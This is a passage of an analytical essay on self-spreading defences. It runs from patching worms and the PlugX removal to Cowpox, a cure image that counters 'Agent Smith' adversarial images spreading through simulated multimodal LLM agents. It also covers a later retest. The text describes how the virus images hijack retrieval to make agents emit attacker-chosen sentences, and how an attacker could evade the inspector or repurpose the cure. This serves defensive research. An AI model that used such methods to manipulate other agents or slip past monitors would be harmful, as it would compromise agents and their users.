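A faster patching worm could make up for a late start. If it spread twice as fast as the malicious worm, it would reach about 95% of the 300,000 machines by the same equations, even though it started on one machine when the malicious worm was already on 30. A list of vulnerable machines compiled in advance might make it that fast. Weaver and Ellis reply that the attacker can use the same tricks, so a defender should assume equal speeds. That is the right assumption for planning, but it may be too pessimistic about a particular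 worm, since not every attacker writes an efficient one.

The outcome is very different if the patching worm can also take over infected machines. Suppose it converts them as easily as it enters clean ones, and the malicious worm can't take them back:

db/dt = kbs − kwb

dw/dt = kw(s + b)

The patching worm now reaches every machine in the end, however late it starts. But most machines may be infected before it gets to them. If *R* is the number of machines that either worm holds at the moment of release, divided by the number that the patching worm holds, the infected share peaks at (√R − 1)/(√R + 1). The share of machines that the patching worm reaches before the malicious one does is ln R/(R − 1). For a very large population, this gives:

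| Machines at release (malicious : patching) | Patched in the end, no displacement | Peak infected share, with displacement | Ever infected, with displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 : 1 | 0.1% | 94% | 99% |
| 30 : 1 | 3% | 70% | 89% |
| 1,024 : 1,024 | 50% | 17% | 31% |
| 1 : 1,024 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the first row, the ability to displace its rival turns the patching worm's total defeat into a total victory, but the malicious worm has infected 99% of the machines by then. A late cure may be enough if the malicious worm is waiting for a set date to flood a website, as Blaster was, but it can't undo the theft if the worm steals passwords within seconds.

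Starting early, or from many places, helps in both versions of the race. The patch-sharing machines in Shakkottai and Srikant's model had both advantages.

Displacing a malicious worm is also hard in practice. Weaver and Ellis say that attackers normally close the hole they used, and that some worms close it by accident because the exploited program stops answering requests, as happened with Blaster on Windows 2000. Unless the hole is left open, a patching worm can get in only through another hole or a flaw in the malicious worm itself. Weaver and Ellis admit that patch management can't reliably rescue a compromised machine either, since malicious programs often switch off the software that would remove them.

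For machines that are not yet infected, they think patch management is clearly better than a patching worm. It doesn't need to search for targets, can keep its connections open in advance, and can send the same update to every machine at once. This argument is convincing for a company that manages its own computers, but less so for the owner of a cheap home router, who may not know that the router needs updates.

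### Wifatch, the worm in home routers

Linux.Wifatch spread among such devices. An independent researcher noticed it on his own router in 2014, and the antivirus company Symantec published a description in October 2015. Symantec estimated that it was on tens of thousands of devices, mostly home routers and other small internet-connected equipment. It got in mainly by trying weak or factory-set passwords over Telnet, an old service for controlling a device remotely.

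Once inside, Wifatch removed other malware it recognised and shut down Telnet so that the next intruder could not get in the same way. Anybody who then tried to connect through Telnet got a message advising them to change the password and update the device's software. The infected devices passed updates to one another over a peer-to-peer network. Symantec watched the network for months and did not see its operators use it for an attack.

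Wifatch dealt with several of the old objections better than Welchia had. Its authors could correct mistakes through the peer-to-peer network, whereas Welchia's author had only an expiry date. They also signed their commands cryptographically so that a stranger could not easily take over the devices. There seems to be no record of Wifatch causing an outage on the scale of Welchia's. But it still didn't ask for permission, and it disabled a service that some owners may have been using. On many devices, the repair lasted only until a restart, which removed Wifatch and left the weak password in place.

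The authors, who called themselves the White Team, released source code that October and answered questions about their motives. They said they had written Wifatch to learn, to understand, for fun and for people's security, in that order. They also said that owners could trust them, but that this was no help because somebody might steal the signing key or find a bug that let anybody in. They were right, because the signature kept other attackers out only while the key stayed secret and the code that checked it had no flaws, and owners could not verify either.

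### The PlugX removal, a cure that did not spread

On 14 January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program for controlling computers remotely and stealing data, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department attributed this version to a hacking group known as Mustang Panda, which it said the Chinese government had paid. PlugX spread by itself through USB drives, but the FBI's fix did not spread by itself.

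Computers infected with PlugX regularly contacted a server at a fixed IP address for orders. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia gained control of that address, which the attackers had abandoned, and soon saw between 90,000 and 100,000 different IP addresses contacting it every day. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French police and Sekoia developed a way to send that command, and the FBI used the same method on computers in the United States under court warrants, the first of which it obtained in August 2024.

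Most of the technical objections no longer applied because the cure did not spread itself. Only infected machines would contact the server, so the cure never touched healthy ones and created no scanning traffic. The FBI could test its one short command beforehand, and said the command did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. The FBI could also stop at any time by not answering, and could limit the cure to computers in the United States by choosing which addresses to answer. Weaver and Ellis had warned that a worm could not be relied on to stay within a country's borders, and that even a government-approved worm that crossed them might break another country's law or look like an act of war.

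The owners did not consent beforehand, and the FBI told them afterwards through their internet providers. But a judge had approved the operation, and the owners knew whom to blame if something went wrong. Neither was true of Welchia or Wifatch. A handful of warrants covered thousands of machines, which weakens Dave C's argument that legal process would be too cumbersome.

The procedure was slow. About 16 months passed between Sekoia's taking over the address and the announcement, and PlugX had been spreading for years before that. This procedure would be useless against a worm that doubles every 50 seconds. It also needed some luck, since the attackers had left their server's address free for someone else to take and had built a delete command into their program.

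The command could not reach computers that were switched off or offline, and each country had to decide for itself whether to allow the clean-up. The command was a cure but not a vaccine, so a cleaned computer could catch PlugX again from an infected USB drive. Sekoia had considered a version that would also clean any drive plugged into the computer, but warned that this was more intrusive and might damage people's files.

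## Cowpox, a cure image that agents pass to one another

Unlike the PlugX clean-up, Cowpox relies on a cure that agents pass to one another. Wu and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 as the first defence of its kind for agents that handle images. The name refers to the mild cattle disease that early vaccinators gave people to protect them from smallpox. Cowpox is meant to protect agents from Agent Smith, the attack in which an altered picture spread through a simulated population.

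### The attack it answers

In the simulation that Gu and colleagues built, a chat between two agents has five steps:

1. The questioner writes a short plan, based on its recent chats.
2. Its retrieval module picks the image in its album that best matches the plan.
3. The questioner writes a question about the image and sends both to its partner.
4. The partner answers.
5. Both agents save the question and the answer, and the partner also saves the image.

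By default, an agent keeps only its last three exchanges and its last ten images. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read pictures, writes the text, and another model, CLIP, handles retrieval.

The malicious image, or virus, must be the best match for almost any plan, so that its carrier keeps sending it. It must also make both agents produce a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker. The two effects reinforce each other, because once that sentence is among an agent's recent chats, the agent's next plan tends to match the virus even better.

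Gu and colleagues started from an ordinary artwork and used a computer to adjust it against 512 recorded exchanges, so that it would also work in new conversations. In some versions they altered only a thin border, and in others they altered every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice.

In a test with 256 agents holding varied conversations, an image with a border of width 6 caused 81% of agents to misbehave at round 16 and 98% at round 24. Writing the malicious instruction in plain words, either in the chat or on the picture, infected no agents. Images with thinner borders sometimes failed because the agents carrying them stopped producing the exact sentence, even though the images kept spreading.

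To save computing time, the run with a million agents began with the image in 1,024 albums, not with the single infected agent described in the paper's summary. This makes little difference to the threat, because by the researchers' formula, starting from one agent would take about 14 more rounds if every exposure caused an infection. Gu and colleagues calculated how quickly agents would have to recover for the infection to die out, but left open how to make them recover that quickly.

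### From a flagged answer to a spreading cure

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one agent and knows which models the agents use. The defender fully controls a few agents and cannot change the others. The defender's agents chat like all the rest, with some extra steps:

1. When a defender agent answers a question, a language model inspects the answer for malicious content. It picks the wording of its instructions at random from a pool, which makes it harder for an attacker to craft an answer that slips through.
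2. If the inspector flags the answer, the defender agent takes the image that came with the question and builds a cure image that retrieval will rank slightly higher.
3. The cure replaces the virus in the defender agent's album.
4. When the defender agent next asks a question, and its recent chats resemble the flagged one, retrieval picks the cure and the agent sends it to its partner.
5. The partner saves the cure like any other image. If it also holds the virus, the cure now outranks the virus, so the partner talks about a harmless picture and sends that on.

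Wu and colleagues follow one agent, a mouse character named Mary, through these events. Mary received the virus in round 3 and was spreading it by round 4. In round 25 another agent happened to send Mary the cure, and in round 26 Mary passed on the cure instead of the virus. Mary's album then held both images, and the cure scored slightly higher.

An agent that gets the cure before the virus is protected in the same way, so the image is also a vaccine. The protection lasts only until newer images push the cure out of the album.

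The defender can make the cure in two ways. One is to repair the virus image by adjusting it further. In principle, the adjustment should both raise the image's retrieval score and move the model's output away from the harmful sentence. Wu and colleagues found that, with enough adjustment, raising the score alone was enough in most cases. They suspect that the further adjustment erases the image's harmful effect, much as a neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one.

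The repair also recovers much of what the original picture showed. The researchers made 200 virus images from harmless ones, repaired them, and compared agents' answers about each version using BLEU, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers about border-attack viruses of width 6 scored 0.01 against answers about the original images, and answers about the repaired images scored 0.85.

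The other way is to boost a harmless image. The defender agent keeps a collection of harmless images from earlier chats, takes one that already scores well, and adjusts it until it outranks the virus. The adjustment also keeps the image close to its caption, so agents still retrieve it in ordinary conversation. This method suits cases where the virus image contains nothing worth saving.

The published repair procedure never tests whether the finished cure is harmless before the agent starts sending it. If a repair raised the retrieval score but left the harmful output intact, the defender would be spreading a more contagious virus. Running the inspector on the model's response to the new image would be an easy precaution.

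### How reliable the inspector is

Wu and colleagues tested the inspector on a mix of malicious outputs and ordinary chats. With one check, it missed 12.5% and raised false alarms on 2.8%. With three checks, any one of which could flag an item, misses fell to 3.0% and false alarms rose to 7.9%.

The two error figures are probably shares of all the test items rather than error rates in the usual sense, because in both tests they and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%. If half the items were malicious, the inspector missed a quarter of the malicious ones with one check and 6% with three. Three independent checks that each missed a quarter would together miss only 1.6%, so the inspector probably has trouble with the same outputs every time.

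The Cowpox paper admits that its inspector is not very strong but argues that it doesn't need to be, because a defender agent usually meets the virus several times and has several chances to notice it. That argument is reasonable for missed detections, unless the inspector always overlooks that kind of virus.

Wu and colleagues argue that few harmless images will be misjudged because so few agents inspect anything. Four defender agents would answer about 128 questions in 64 rounds and, at the reported rates, raise roughly four to ten false alarms. This count leaves out the effects of each false alarm, which can produce a contagious cure for something that was never harmful. The damage is probably mild, since the cure itself would normally be a harmless picture. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the agents' answers to standard questions about images, Cowpox made almost no difference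 to the scores of a population without the virus.

### When the cure wins

The race between Cowpox and the virus resembles the race between worms in which the patching worm can displace its rival. The main difference is that the virus can sometimes take a cured agent back. Let *r* be the infected share of agents, *c* the cured share, and *s* the share that has neither image. Ignoring forgetting for now:

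dr/dt = ½[βrs − (ε − η)rc]

dc/dt = ½[δcs + (ε − η)rc]

- β is the chance that an infected questioner infects an untouched partner, as in the equation for a single infection.
- δ (delta) is the chance that a cured questioner passes the cure to an untouched partner.
- ε (epsilon) is the chance that a cured questioner converts an infected partner.
- η (eta) is the chance that an infected questioner converts a cured partner.

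A random pair has a cured questioner and an infected answerer with probability *rc*, and the reverse with the same probability. The cure gains agents in the first kind of pair at rate ε and loses them in the second at rate η, so its net gain is (ε − η)*rc*. The factor of ½ is the same as in the equation for a single infection.

If ε is greater than η, both terms in the second equation are positive while there are agents left to convert, so the cured share rises until it reaches everyone and the infection disappears. Wu and colleagues prove this result. They set δ equal to ε to simplify the proof, but the argument works for any δ above zero.

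The condition doesn't include β. A more infectious virus infects more agents before the cure reaches them, but they are still eventually cured if the cure converts infected agents at a higher rate than the virus converts cured ones. One version of the proposition also allows ε to equal η, which is slightly wrong because, if the two are equal and no untouched agents remain, the conversions cancel out and the infected share stays constant.

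An example without untouched agents shows the speed. Every agent is then either infected or cured, so *r* = 1 − *c* and the second equation becomes:

dc/dt = ½(ε − η)c(1 − c)

With ε = 0.6 and η = 0.2, the factor in front is 0.2. If 3% of agents start out cured, the cured share is about 19% after 10 rounds, 63% after 20, 93% after 30 and 97% after 35. If η were 0.5, the condition would still hold, but going from 3% to 97% would take about 139 rounds. The proof therefore guarantees that the cure eventually displaces the virus, but it doesn't show how much harm the virus does first.

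Wu and colleagues derive the condition for agents with unlimited memory. This assumption matters because their simulated agents hold only ten images, so a cured agent can lose the cure and become vulnerable again. If both images drop out at the same rate γ, accounting for this means subtracting γ*r* from the first equation and γ*c* from the second.

With ε = 0.6 and η = 0.2 again, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the infection still dies out if the cure passes to untouched agents as easily as to infected ones (δ = 0.6). But if δ is only 0.1, the population settles with about 41% of agents infected, 23% cured and 36% untouched, even though ε is still three times η. Untouched agents pick up the cure too rarely, so the infection always has new agents to spread to.

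δ could be low because the cure gets its high rank from recent chats that resemble the malicious one. For an agent whose conversations have been normal, the cure may rank no higher than the other nine pictures. The boosted image should rank higher in this case, since its creators tried to keep its rank high in ordinary conversation. The calculation also leaves out the new cures that defender agents can produce when the virus comes back.

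### The main experiment

Wu and colleagues simulated 128 agents for 64 rounds, with four of them (about 3%) acting as defenders. They tried two border attacks and two pixel attacks. The pixel figure is the largest change allowed on a scale of 255. The results below are from their main table.

| Attack | Defence | Peak current infection | Current infection, round 50 | Infected at least once by round 32 |
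|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, width 6 | repaired virus | 74.22% | 3.13% | 90.63% |
| | boosted image | 73.44% | 3.13% | 89.84% |
| | none | 99.21% | 93.75% | 100% |
| Border, width 8 | repaired virus | 75.78% | 1.56% | 91.41% |
| | boosted image | 78.13% | 0.00% | 92.19% |
| | none | 99.21% | 98.84% | 100% |
| Pixel, 8 | repaired virus | 55.47% | 3.13% | 83.59% |
| | boosted image | 54.69% | 0.78% | 84.38% |
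| | none | 99.21% | 96.88% | 93.75% |
| Pixel, 16 | repaired virus | 68.75% | 2.34% | 89.84% |
| | boosted image | 71.09% | 3.13% | 90.63% |
| | none | 100% | 93.75% | 100% |

With a border attack of width 6 and the repaired virus as the cure, about nine in ten of the 128 agents had been infected by round 32, but only four were still misbehaving at round 50. Cowpox cured most of the infected agents but protected few from infection.

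A late cure can't undo harm already done, just as removing a worm doesn't make stolen passwords secret again. Gu and colleagues showed that their image could also make agents produce a command for another program to run.

The undefended row for width 6 contains a mistake. It gives a current infection rate of 60.94% at round 16 and a cumulative rate of 43.75%, but the current rate cannot exceed the cumulative rate, which includes every agent infected so far. The same figures appear in the undefended row for the stronger pixel attack, so one row may be a copy of the other. The 93.75% is therefore doubtful, but the comparison is probably still valid because the other undefended runs also ended with nearly all agents infected.

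Nearly every figure in the table is a whole number of agents out of 128, which suggests that each row comes from a single run, so differences of a few agents between the two cures may be chance. Wu and colleagues say that repairing the virus is usually the stronger method. In their table, repairing the virus brought current infection down to 10% at rounds 35 to 39, one or two rounds sooner than the boosted image under every attack, but was no better by round 50.

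The decline was fast once it began. Under the width-6 border attack with the repaired virus, the current infection rate fell from 55% at round 32 to 10% at about round 38. Reproducing that drop in the simplified equation would require a gap of about 0.8 between ε and η, so the cure was considerably stronger in the experiment than in the worked example.

### Why so many agents caught the virus first

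The cure doesn't exist until the virus reaches a defender agent and the inspector detects it. With four defender agents in a random population of 128, the virus will on average have infected about 26 agents before it reaches one of them. That is close to the 30-to-1 start in the race between a malicious worm and a patching worm that can displace it. In that race, infection peaked at 70% of machines, and 89% were infected at some point. In the experiment with the width-6 border attack and the repaired virus, the corresponding figures were 74% and 91%. So the high share of agents infected at some point seems to come mainly from the late start, and would have been hard to avoid even with a perfect cure.

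If this is right, adding defender agents should help because one of them will encounter the virus sooner. Wu and colleagues tested up to 16. The share of agents infected at any one time peaked earlier, and the peak fell from 100% with no defender agents to nearly 40% with 16. The virus also began to lose its ability to spread about ten rounds earlier.

When they also raised the population to 512 but kept four defender agents, the peak came later and was higher. This is a problem for their motivating case of millions of agents on phones and in vehicles. With four defender agents in a population of a million, about 200,000 agents would be infected, on average, before a defender met the virus. Keeping the 3% share from the main experiment would take about 30,000 defender agents, which is a small share but more than "a few".

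Starting with more infected agents made less difference. Increasing the initial infections from 1 to 16 moved the whole curve earlier but hardly changed its peak. Wu and colleagues expect that enough initial infections would raise the peak and delay recovery.

### Album size and chat history

Wu and colleagues tested agents with memory albums of 5 to 15 images. Judging by their explanation, smaller albums lowered the peak of current infection because agents lost the virus sooner, but raised the cumulative infection rate because agents also lost the cure and became vulnerable again.

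Gu and colleagues found that an album of two images slowed the attack even without a defence. Under the width-6 border attack, current infection took about 23 rounds to reach 90%, compared with about 18 for an album of ten. A memory this short works less well as protection alongside Cowpox, and an agent that remembers only two images may not be very useful.

A longer chat history helped the cure more clearly than any other setting in these experiments. It lowered the peak of infections and left fewer in the later rounds. The cure ranks highly while an agent's recent chats still contain the malicious content, so an agent with a longer history keeps sending the cure for longer after its own recovery. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the attack gained little from longer histories.

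### Is there a cure for every virus?

Wu and colleagues claim that for any virus there is a cure that ranks at least as high in retrieval. They argue that the attacker has the harder problem, because a virus image must cause the harmful output as well as score high in retrieval, while a cure image only has to score high. The extra requirement can only narrow the attacker's choice of images, so the defender's best possible score is at least as high as the attacker's.

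This is mathematically correct, but the inequality doesn't require the cure to be harmless, so the virus itself would satisfy it. A real cure must also avoid causing the harmful output. The attacker and the defender are therefore searching different sets of images, and the argument doesn't show which set contains the highest score. The claim also allows a tie, which wouldn't guarantee that retrieval picks the cure.

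The claim may well be true in practice. Most pictures don't make a model produce one particular sentence, so the defender has far more images to choose from than the attacker. In the repair results, raising the retrieval score was usually enough to break the attack. The failures with thin borders also suggest that the harmful effect is fragile. A defender can therefore probably find a cure in most cases, though a virus designed to survive further adjustment might be an exception.

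Even if a cure always exists, the defender has to find it in time, and the attacker can respond. The argument doesn't rule out a new virus that outranks the cure. The procedure for boosting an image stops as soon as the image scores higher than the current virus, which leaves room for a new virus to score higher still. A defender could keep raising the cure's score to reduce that room, but a cure with a very high score would also crowd out more of the agents' ordinary pictures.

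Wu and colleagues tested one such response in a run of 128 rounds with four defender agents. The attacker obtained the cure image, adjusted it until it outranked the original cure and caused harmful output again, and released it at round 65. A second wave of infections followed. They report that it peaked much lower than the first, but they give no figure in the text. They explain that the cure's score was already high, so the attacker had trouble beating it while keeping the harmful effect.

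This result suggests that the cure can withstand a simple counter-attack. But the cure was already widespread when the new virus arrived, and the attacker made only one attempt, so the test doesn't show what happens if the two sides keep adapting to each other. The attacker also targeted only the ranking. An attacker who knows about the inspector could choose a harmful output that the inspector overlooks, such as a plausible but false recommendation, and then no defender agent would make a cure.

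The counter-attack also shows how somebody could misuse Cowpox. The attacker's agent receives the cure through normal chats, and the cure is an image that other agents already prefer to retrieve and pass on, so the attacker only has to add the harmful part. Wu and colleagues write in their impact statement that Cowpox strengthens security without introducing new threats. That is hard to reconcile with their own test, even though the counter-attack did worse than the original attack.

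Agents in this system can't check who made an image or why. A signature, like the one on Wifatch's commands, could let them recognise a genuine cure. But checking it would require new software, and Cowpox is meant for agents that the defender can't change. For the same reason, Cowpox also spreads without their operators' permission. That was harmless in a simulation where every agent belonged to the researchers.

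### What the results depend on

All the agents in the main experiment used the same retrieval model, and the defender knew which one. Wu and colleagues say this made the test harder, because a uniform population is more vulnerable to the virus. The setup also helped the defender, because a cure tuned to that one model would outrank the virus in every agent.

They partly addressed this with a mixed population, where each agent received one of two language models and one of two retrieval models at random. The virus did worse there, and Cowpox was almost as effective as before. Their explanation is that a cure has to work only on the retrieval model, while a virus also has to work on the language model. This gives the defender an advantage, but the test doesn't show what happens when agents use retrieval models that the defender has never seen, as they might in a population with many independent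 operators.

The models are also old. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the other language model in the mixed test, date from 2023, and CLIP is older. Newer models may resist the altered images better, which would weaken the attack and perhaps make the cure unnecessary. They may also store and retrieve information in ways that prevent both the attack image and the cure image from working.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one simulated environment, and that both the attack and the defence would need changes in others. They still expect Cowpox to work in most environments where such attacks do, because it spreads by almost the same mechanism. That is a fair argument about how the cure spreads, but it doesn't cover the inspector, which has no counterpart in the attack. The inspector's task was also easy in this study, because the harmful sentences were openly harmful.

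Wu and colleagues also describe repetitive conversation as a limit. The defender agents tend to choose the same one or two cure images, especially when infection is high, and as these images spread, the agents keep returning to the same topics. Wu and colleagues suggest temporarily switching off retrieval in the defender agents and having them send cures based on different pictures. A later retest, *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, made the loss of variety its main criticism.

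The Cowpox paper also says that the cure can't fully restore lost information. A boosted image stops the virus but doesn't recover any of the picture that the attacker altered. The only remedy the paper offers is for the defender agents to back up what they see during normal chats. Four defender agents would receive about 128 images in 64 rounds, while the whole population starts with 1,280, so most of the other agents' images would have no backup.

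## A retest of Cowpox and its effect on healthy agents

Cowpox works because agents retrieve the cure image more readily than the virus. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, published in May 2026, Ma, Yang and Zhang object that a cure that works this way leaves every agent retrieving the same picture. They retested Cowpox and compared it with their own defence, in which each agent cleans its own memory and doesn't pass any protection on to other agents.

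Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the agents' answers to standard questions. The grades dropped sharply during an attack and recovered after the cure had spread. But a population could pass that test even if its agents' own conversations were all about the same picture.

### Retrieval entropy

Retrieval entropy measures how evenly agents spread their choices over the stored images. If *p*ᵢ is the share of retrievals that go to image *i*, it is:

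E = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If agents retrieve each of ten images equally often, every *p*ᵢ is 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. If they always retrieve the same image, the entropy is 0.

Ma, Yang and Zhang divide the population into untouched, infected and cured agents, with shares *s*, *r* and *c*. Each group has its own retrieval entropy, and the entropy of the whole population can't exceed:

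sE_s + rE_r + cE_c + M

*M* is the entropy of the three shares, which is 0 when every agent is in one group. As the cured share approaches 100%, *s*, *r* and *M* all approach 0, leaving only E_c. They take E_c to be about 0 because cured agents keep retrieving the cure.

In the ten-image example, if no infected agents remain and cured agents retrieve only the cure, the limit is about 0.56 when 90% of agents are cured and 0.08 when 99% are. Most of the variety is therefore lost well before the cure reaches every agent.

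### Is the loss permanent?

The argument is valid if its two assumptions hold, but both are doubtful for the agents in the simulation. The cured share may never get near 100%, because agents with ten-image albums can lose the cure. An agent that holds the cure also may not always retrieve it, because its history covers only three exchanges and the attack-like chats that give the cure its high rank may soon drop out.

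Ma, Yang and Zhang call the loss of diversity irreversible, but that doesn't follow even if both assumptions hold. Their result describes a population in which nearly every agent is cured, and doesn't show what happens if the cured share later falls.

The loss could, however, sustain itself long after the virus has gone, at least in a closed simulation where no new pictures come in from outside. An agent forgets the cure only when other pictures push it out of the album, and if most of its partners are sending the cure, the new pictures are more copies of it. Talking about the cure's picture may also lead the agent to plan another conversation about it. Real agents that take new photographs or receive new documents could recover.

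The retest gives some evidence on this. It used the same simulation as the Cowpox paper, with 128 agents, 64 rounds and four agents infected at the start. Ma, Yang and Zhang added up the retrieval entropy from the start of the run and reported it as a percentage of a healthy population's total. This running total hides late changes, so the last two columns below give estimated averages for separate periods. The estimates assume that the healthy population's entropy stayed roughly constant.

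| Attack | Cowpox, total by round 32 | Cowpox, total by round 64 | Estimate, rounds 17–32 | Estimate, rounds 33–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, width 6 | 51% | 41% | 34% | 30% |
| Border, width 8 | 53% | 49% | 37% | 46% |
| Border, width 10 | 57% | 60% | 38% | 63% |
| Pixel, 4 | 55% | 44% | 35% | 33% |
| Pixel, 8 | 52% | 56% | 40% | 61% |
| Pixel, 16 | 53% | 42% | 31% | 32% |
| Pixel, 32 | 57% | 51% | 39% | 45% |

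(There was an eighth setting, a border of width 12, but its figures are identical to those for width 6 in every column, so one row is probably a copy.)

Diversity clearly recovered in two settings and rose somewhat in two others, which is evidence against an irreversible loss. Some of that rise may have come from the virus disappearing, since infected agents also retrieve one image repeatedly. Without a defence, the total by round 64 was 27–29% of the healthy level.

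The pixel attack of 16 best separates the effect of the cure from that of the virus. Only 7% of agents were still misbehaving at round 24, yet retrieval in the second half of the run was about a third as diverse as in a healthy population. The virus can't explain much of that difference. This is good evidence that the cure itself narrows what agents retrieve, and that the effect can last at least 40 rounds.

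The evidence that agents also *talked* more alike is much weaker. Ma, Yang and Zhang measured how widely the meanings of the chats were scattered around their average. Over the run, the scatter averaged 0.47 to 0.58 with Cowpox, against 0.51 in the healthy population and 0.21 to 0.27 with no defence. A population split between cured agents and agents repeating the malicious sentence would also have high scatter, so the early rounds make Cowpox look better than it should. But at round 64, too, some Cowpox scores were above the healthy population's and some were below.

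Cowpox did change the average topic, moving it by 0.16 to 0.40 on a measure where 0 means no difference from the healthy population. The paper's text gives the range as 0.26 to 0.40, which leaves out the two best results in its own table. A shift in topic can matter, but it isn't a loss of variety.

### How an agent can find the virus by itself

The alternative is called Foresight-Guided Local Purification. It relies on the observation that an infected agent gives much the same response whoever it is talking to. Each agent goes through these steps before it talks to anyone:

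1. It takes four personas, with different names, genders and personalities, from a prepared pool and arranges them in two pairs.
2. It simulates a chat between each pair, using its own album. The simulated questioner makes a plan, retrieves a picture and asks about it, and the simulated partner answers.
3. It checks how varied the retrieved pictures were and how varied the chats were. If both fall below thresholds taken from healthy populations, it treats itself as infected.
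4. It compares the average meaning of these chats with the average from its previous simulation. A sudden jump suggests that the virus has just arrived, so the agent deletes its newest picture and newest chat record.
5. If there was no jump, the virus has probably been there for some time. The agent splits its album in half, tests each half in the same way, and keeps splitting any half that looks infected. Once a suspicious group has three pictures or fewer, it deletes the whole group.

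An agent with ten pictures might flag one group of five, split it into groups of two and three, and delete the group of two. It may lose a harmless picture along with the virus, but it doesn't have to work out which of the two was malicious.

The check relies heavily on each agent having different personas. It found 95% of infected agents when the personas differed, but only 23% when all of an agent's personas were identical.

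Under the published formulas, two pairs give only two retrieved pictures to compare, so the entropy is 0 if the pictures match and 0.69 if they don't. A healthy agent choosing at random from ten pictures would get a match 10% of the time. That is close to the result Ma, Yang and Zhang got using entropy alone, which was false alarms for 12% of healthy agents. Also requiring the chats to be similar cut false alarms to about 7%.

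### The infection results

Across the eight attack settings, local removal kept the cumulative infection rate at or below 5.47% (seven of 128 agents). In most settings the rate was zero, because the four infected agents deleted the virus before the first conversation. With Cowpox, the cumulative rate was usually close to 100%.

The clearest figures come from a test of several models under the pixel attack of 16:

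| Model | Defence | Peak current infection | Current infection, round 24 | Infected at least once by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Cowpox | 41% | 7% | 95% |
| | local removal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2 | none | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| | Cowpox | 74% | 53% | 100% |
| | local removal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | none | 91% | 88% | 100% |
| | Cowpox | 83% | 67% | 100% |
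| | local removal | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same test included InstructBLIP, but its infection rates are identical to InternVL2's for every method, so they add nothing reliable.

These figures strongly support the claim that local removal prevents infections when every agent uses it, but they are weaker evidence that Cowpox fails to cure. Apart from the peak, the results tables give current infection only at rounds 8, 16 and 24, and in the original experiments it didn't fall to 10% until rounds 35 to 40. Ma, Yang and Zhang also write that current infection under Cowpox later dropped to zero. The retest therefore supports both the main claim for Cowpox, that it brings a population back from an outbreak, and the finding that nearly every agent catches the virus first.

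On LLaVA-1.5, Cowpox did better in the retest than in the original paper, where the peak under the same attack was about 70%. The reason is unclear because the description of the new setup doesn't give the number of Cowpox defender agents. In the original tests, using 16 defenders instead of four cut the peak to about 40%.

### False alarms and lost pictures

Local removal also affects healthy agents. In a separate test with 800 agents, it found 88–100% of the infected ones, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 6–7% of the healthy ones. Ma, Yang and Zhang say that 70% of the 800 agents carried the virus, but the reported precision and accuracy only fit an infection rate of 30%.

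In the main experiment, 3% of agents started out infected. At the same error rates, about two thirds of the alarms at the start would be false. If all 128 agents checked themselves every round, they would raise about eight false alarms a round, or more than 500 over the whole run, compared with perhaps four to ten from Cowpox's four defenders.

However, a single false alarm does far less harm with local removal. The agent may delete its latest picture, or a few pictures after a search, but this doesn't affect other agents. With Cowpox, a false alarm can start a new cure spreading through the population.

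In another test, where 80% of 1,000 agents held one or two viruses, local removal eliminated 97.7% of the viruses but kept only 80.6% of the harmless pictures. An agent could lose an important picture this way, such as the only photograph of a damaged part.

Ma, Yang and Zhang nevertheless report that their method kept 100% of normal retrieval diversity in every setting with LLaVA-1.5. Two separate runs would rarely match exactly, so they probably capped the figure at 100%. Even so, it suggests that the deletions did little harm there. On InternVL2, total diversity had fallen to 54% of normal by round 64, although no agent was infected. The virus can't have caused that loss, so the deletions are an obvious possible cause. Cowpox did much worse on this model, at 18%, but the 54% result is still a problem for the claim that local removal fully preserves a population's diversity.

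### The computing cost

Using four personas took twice as long as using one, and using eight took four times as long. These figures compare only versions of the defence, so they don't measure how much time the defence adds compared with having none.

In one round, 128 agents hold 64 real conversations. If each agent also simulates two conversations, that adds 256 more, so the population does about five times as much chatting as before, plus album searches. Ma, Yang and Zhang suggest that devices could run the simulations while idle. That might suit a phone that charges overnight, but an agent that handles messages all day would have to let some through unchecked or make people wait.

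Cowpox puts its extra work, the inspections and the making of cures, on a few agents.

### Is the comparison fair?

Local removal ran on every agent, while Cowpox is designed for a defender who controls only a few. If the defender installed local removal on only four of the 128 agents, the other 124 would keep infecting one another. In the earlier example with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, making 3% of agents completely immune lowers the settled infection rate only from 75% to 72%. With four defenders, Cowpox reduced current infection to a few per cent.

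The results show that a company running all of its own agents would probably do better to clean each one than to release a cure among them, if it has enough computing power. But nobody has tested local removal when only some of the agents use it, so it hasn't been shown to work in a mixed population with many operators. I therefore don't think the results show that local removal is a better version of Cowpox.

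Cowpox also has the different aim of recovering from an outbreak that has already begun, so cumulative infection is a harsh measure of it. But local removal did well at recovery too. When Ma, Yang and Zhang infected 32 of the 128 agents at the start, infection rose briefly and returned to zero within two or three rounds.

They tested their own method against someone else's, using measures they chose. They also misstate what Cowpox needs to succeed, writing that the cure must convert infected agents faster than the virus infects healthy ones. The proof by Wu and colleagues only requires the cure to convert infected agents faster than the virus converts cured ones. The mistake makes Cowpox look harder to get working than it is, but it doesn't affect the measurements.

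In these tests, neither defence faced a determined attacker. Ma, Yang and Zhang argue that theirs is naturally robust because a virus has to make agents repeat themselves to work, and the defence detects that repetition. They offer no experiment to support this. An agent counts itself as infected only if both its retrieved pictures and its chats lack variety, so a virus that spread reliably but left the chats varied might escape detection. The simulation always used the same malicious sentence, which made it unusually easy to notice.

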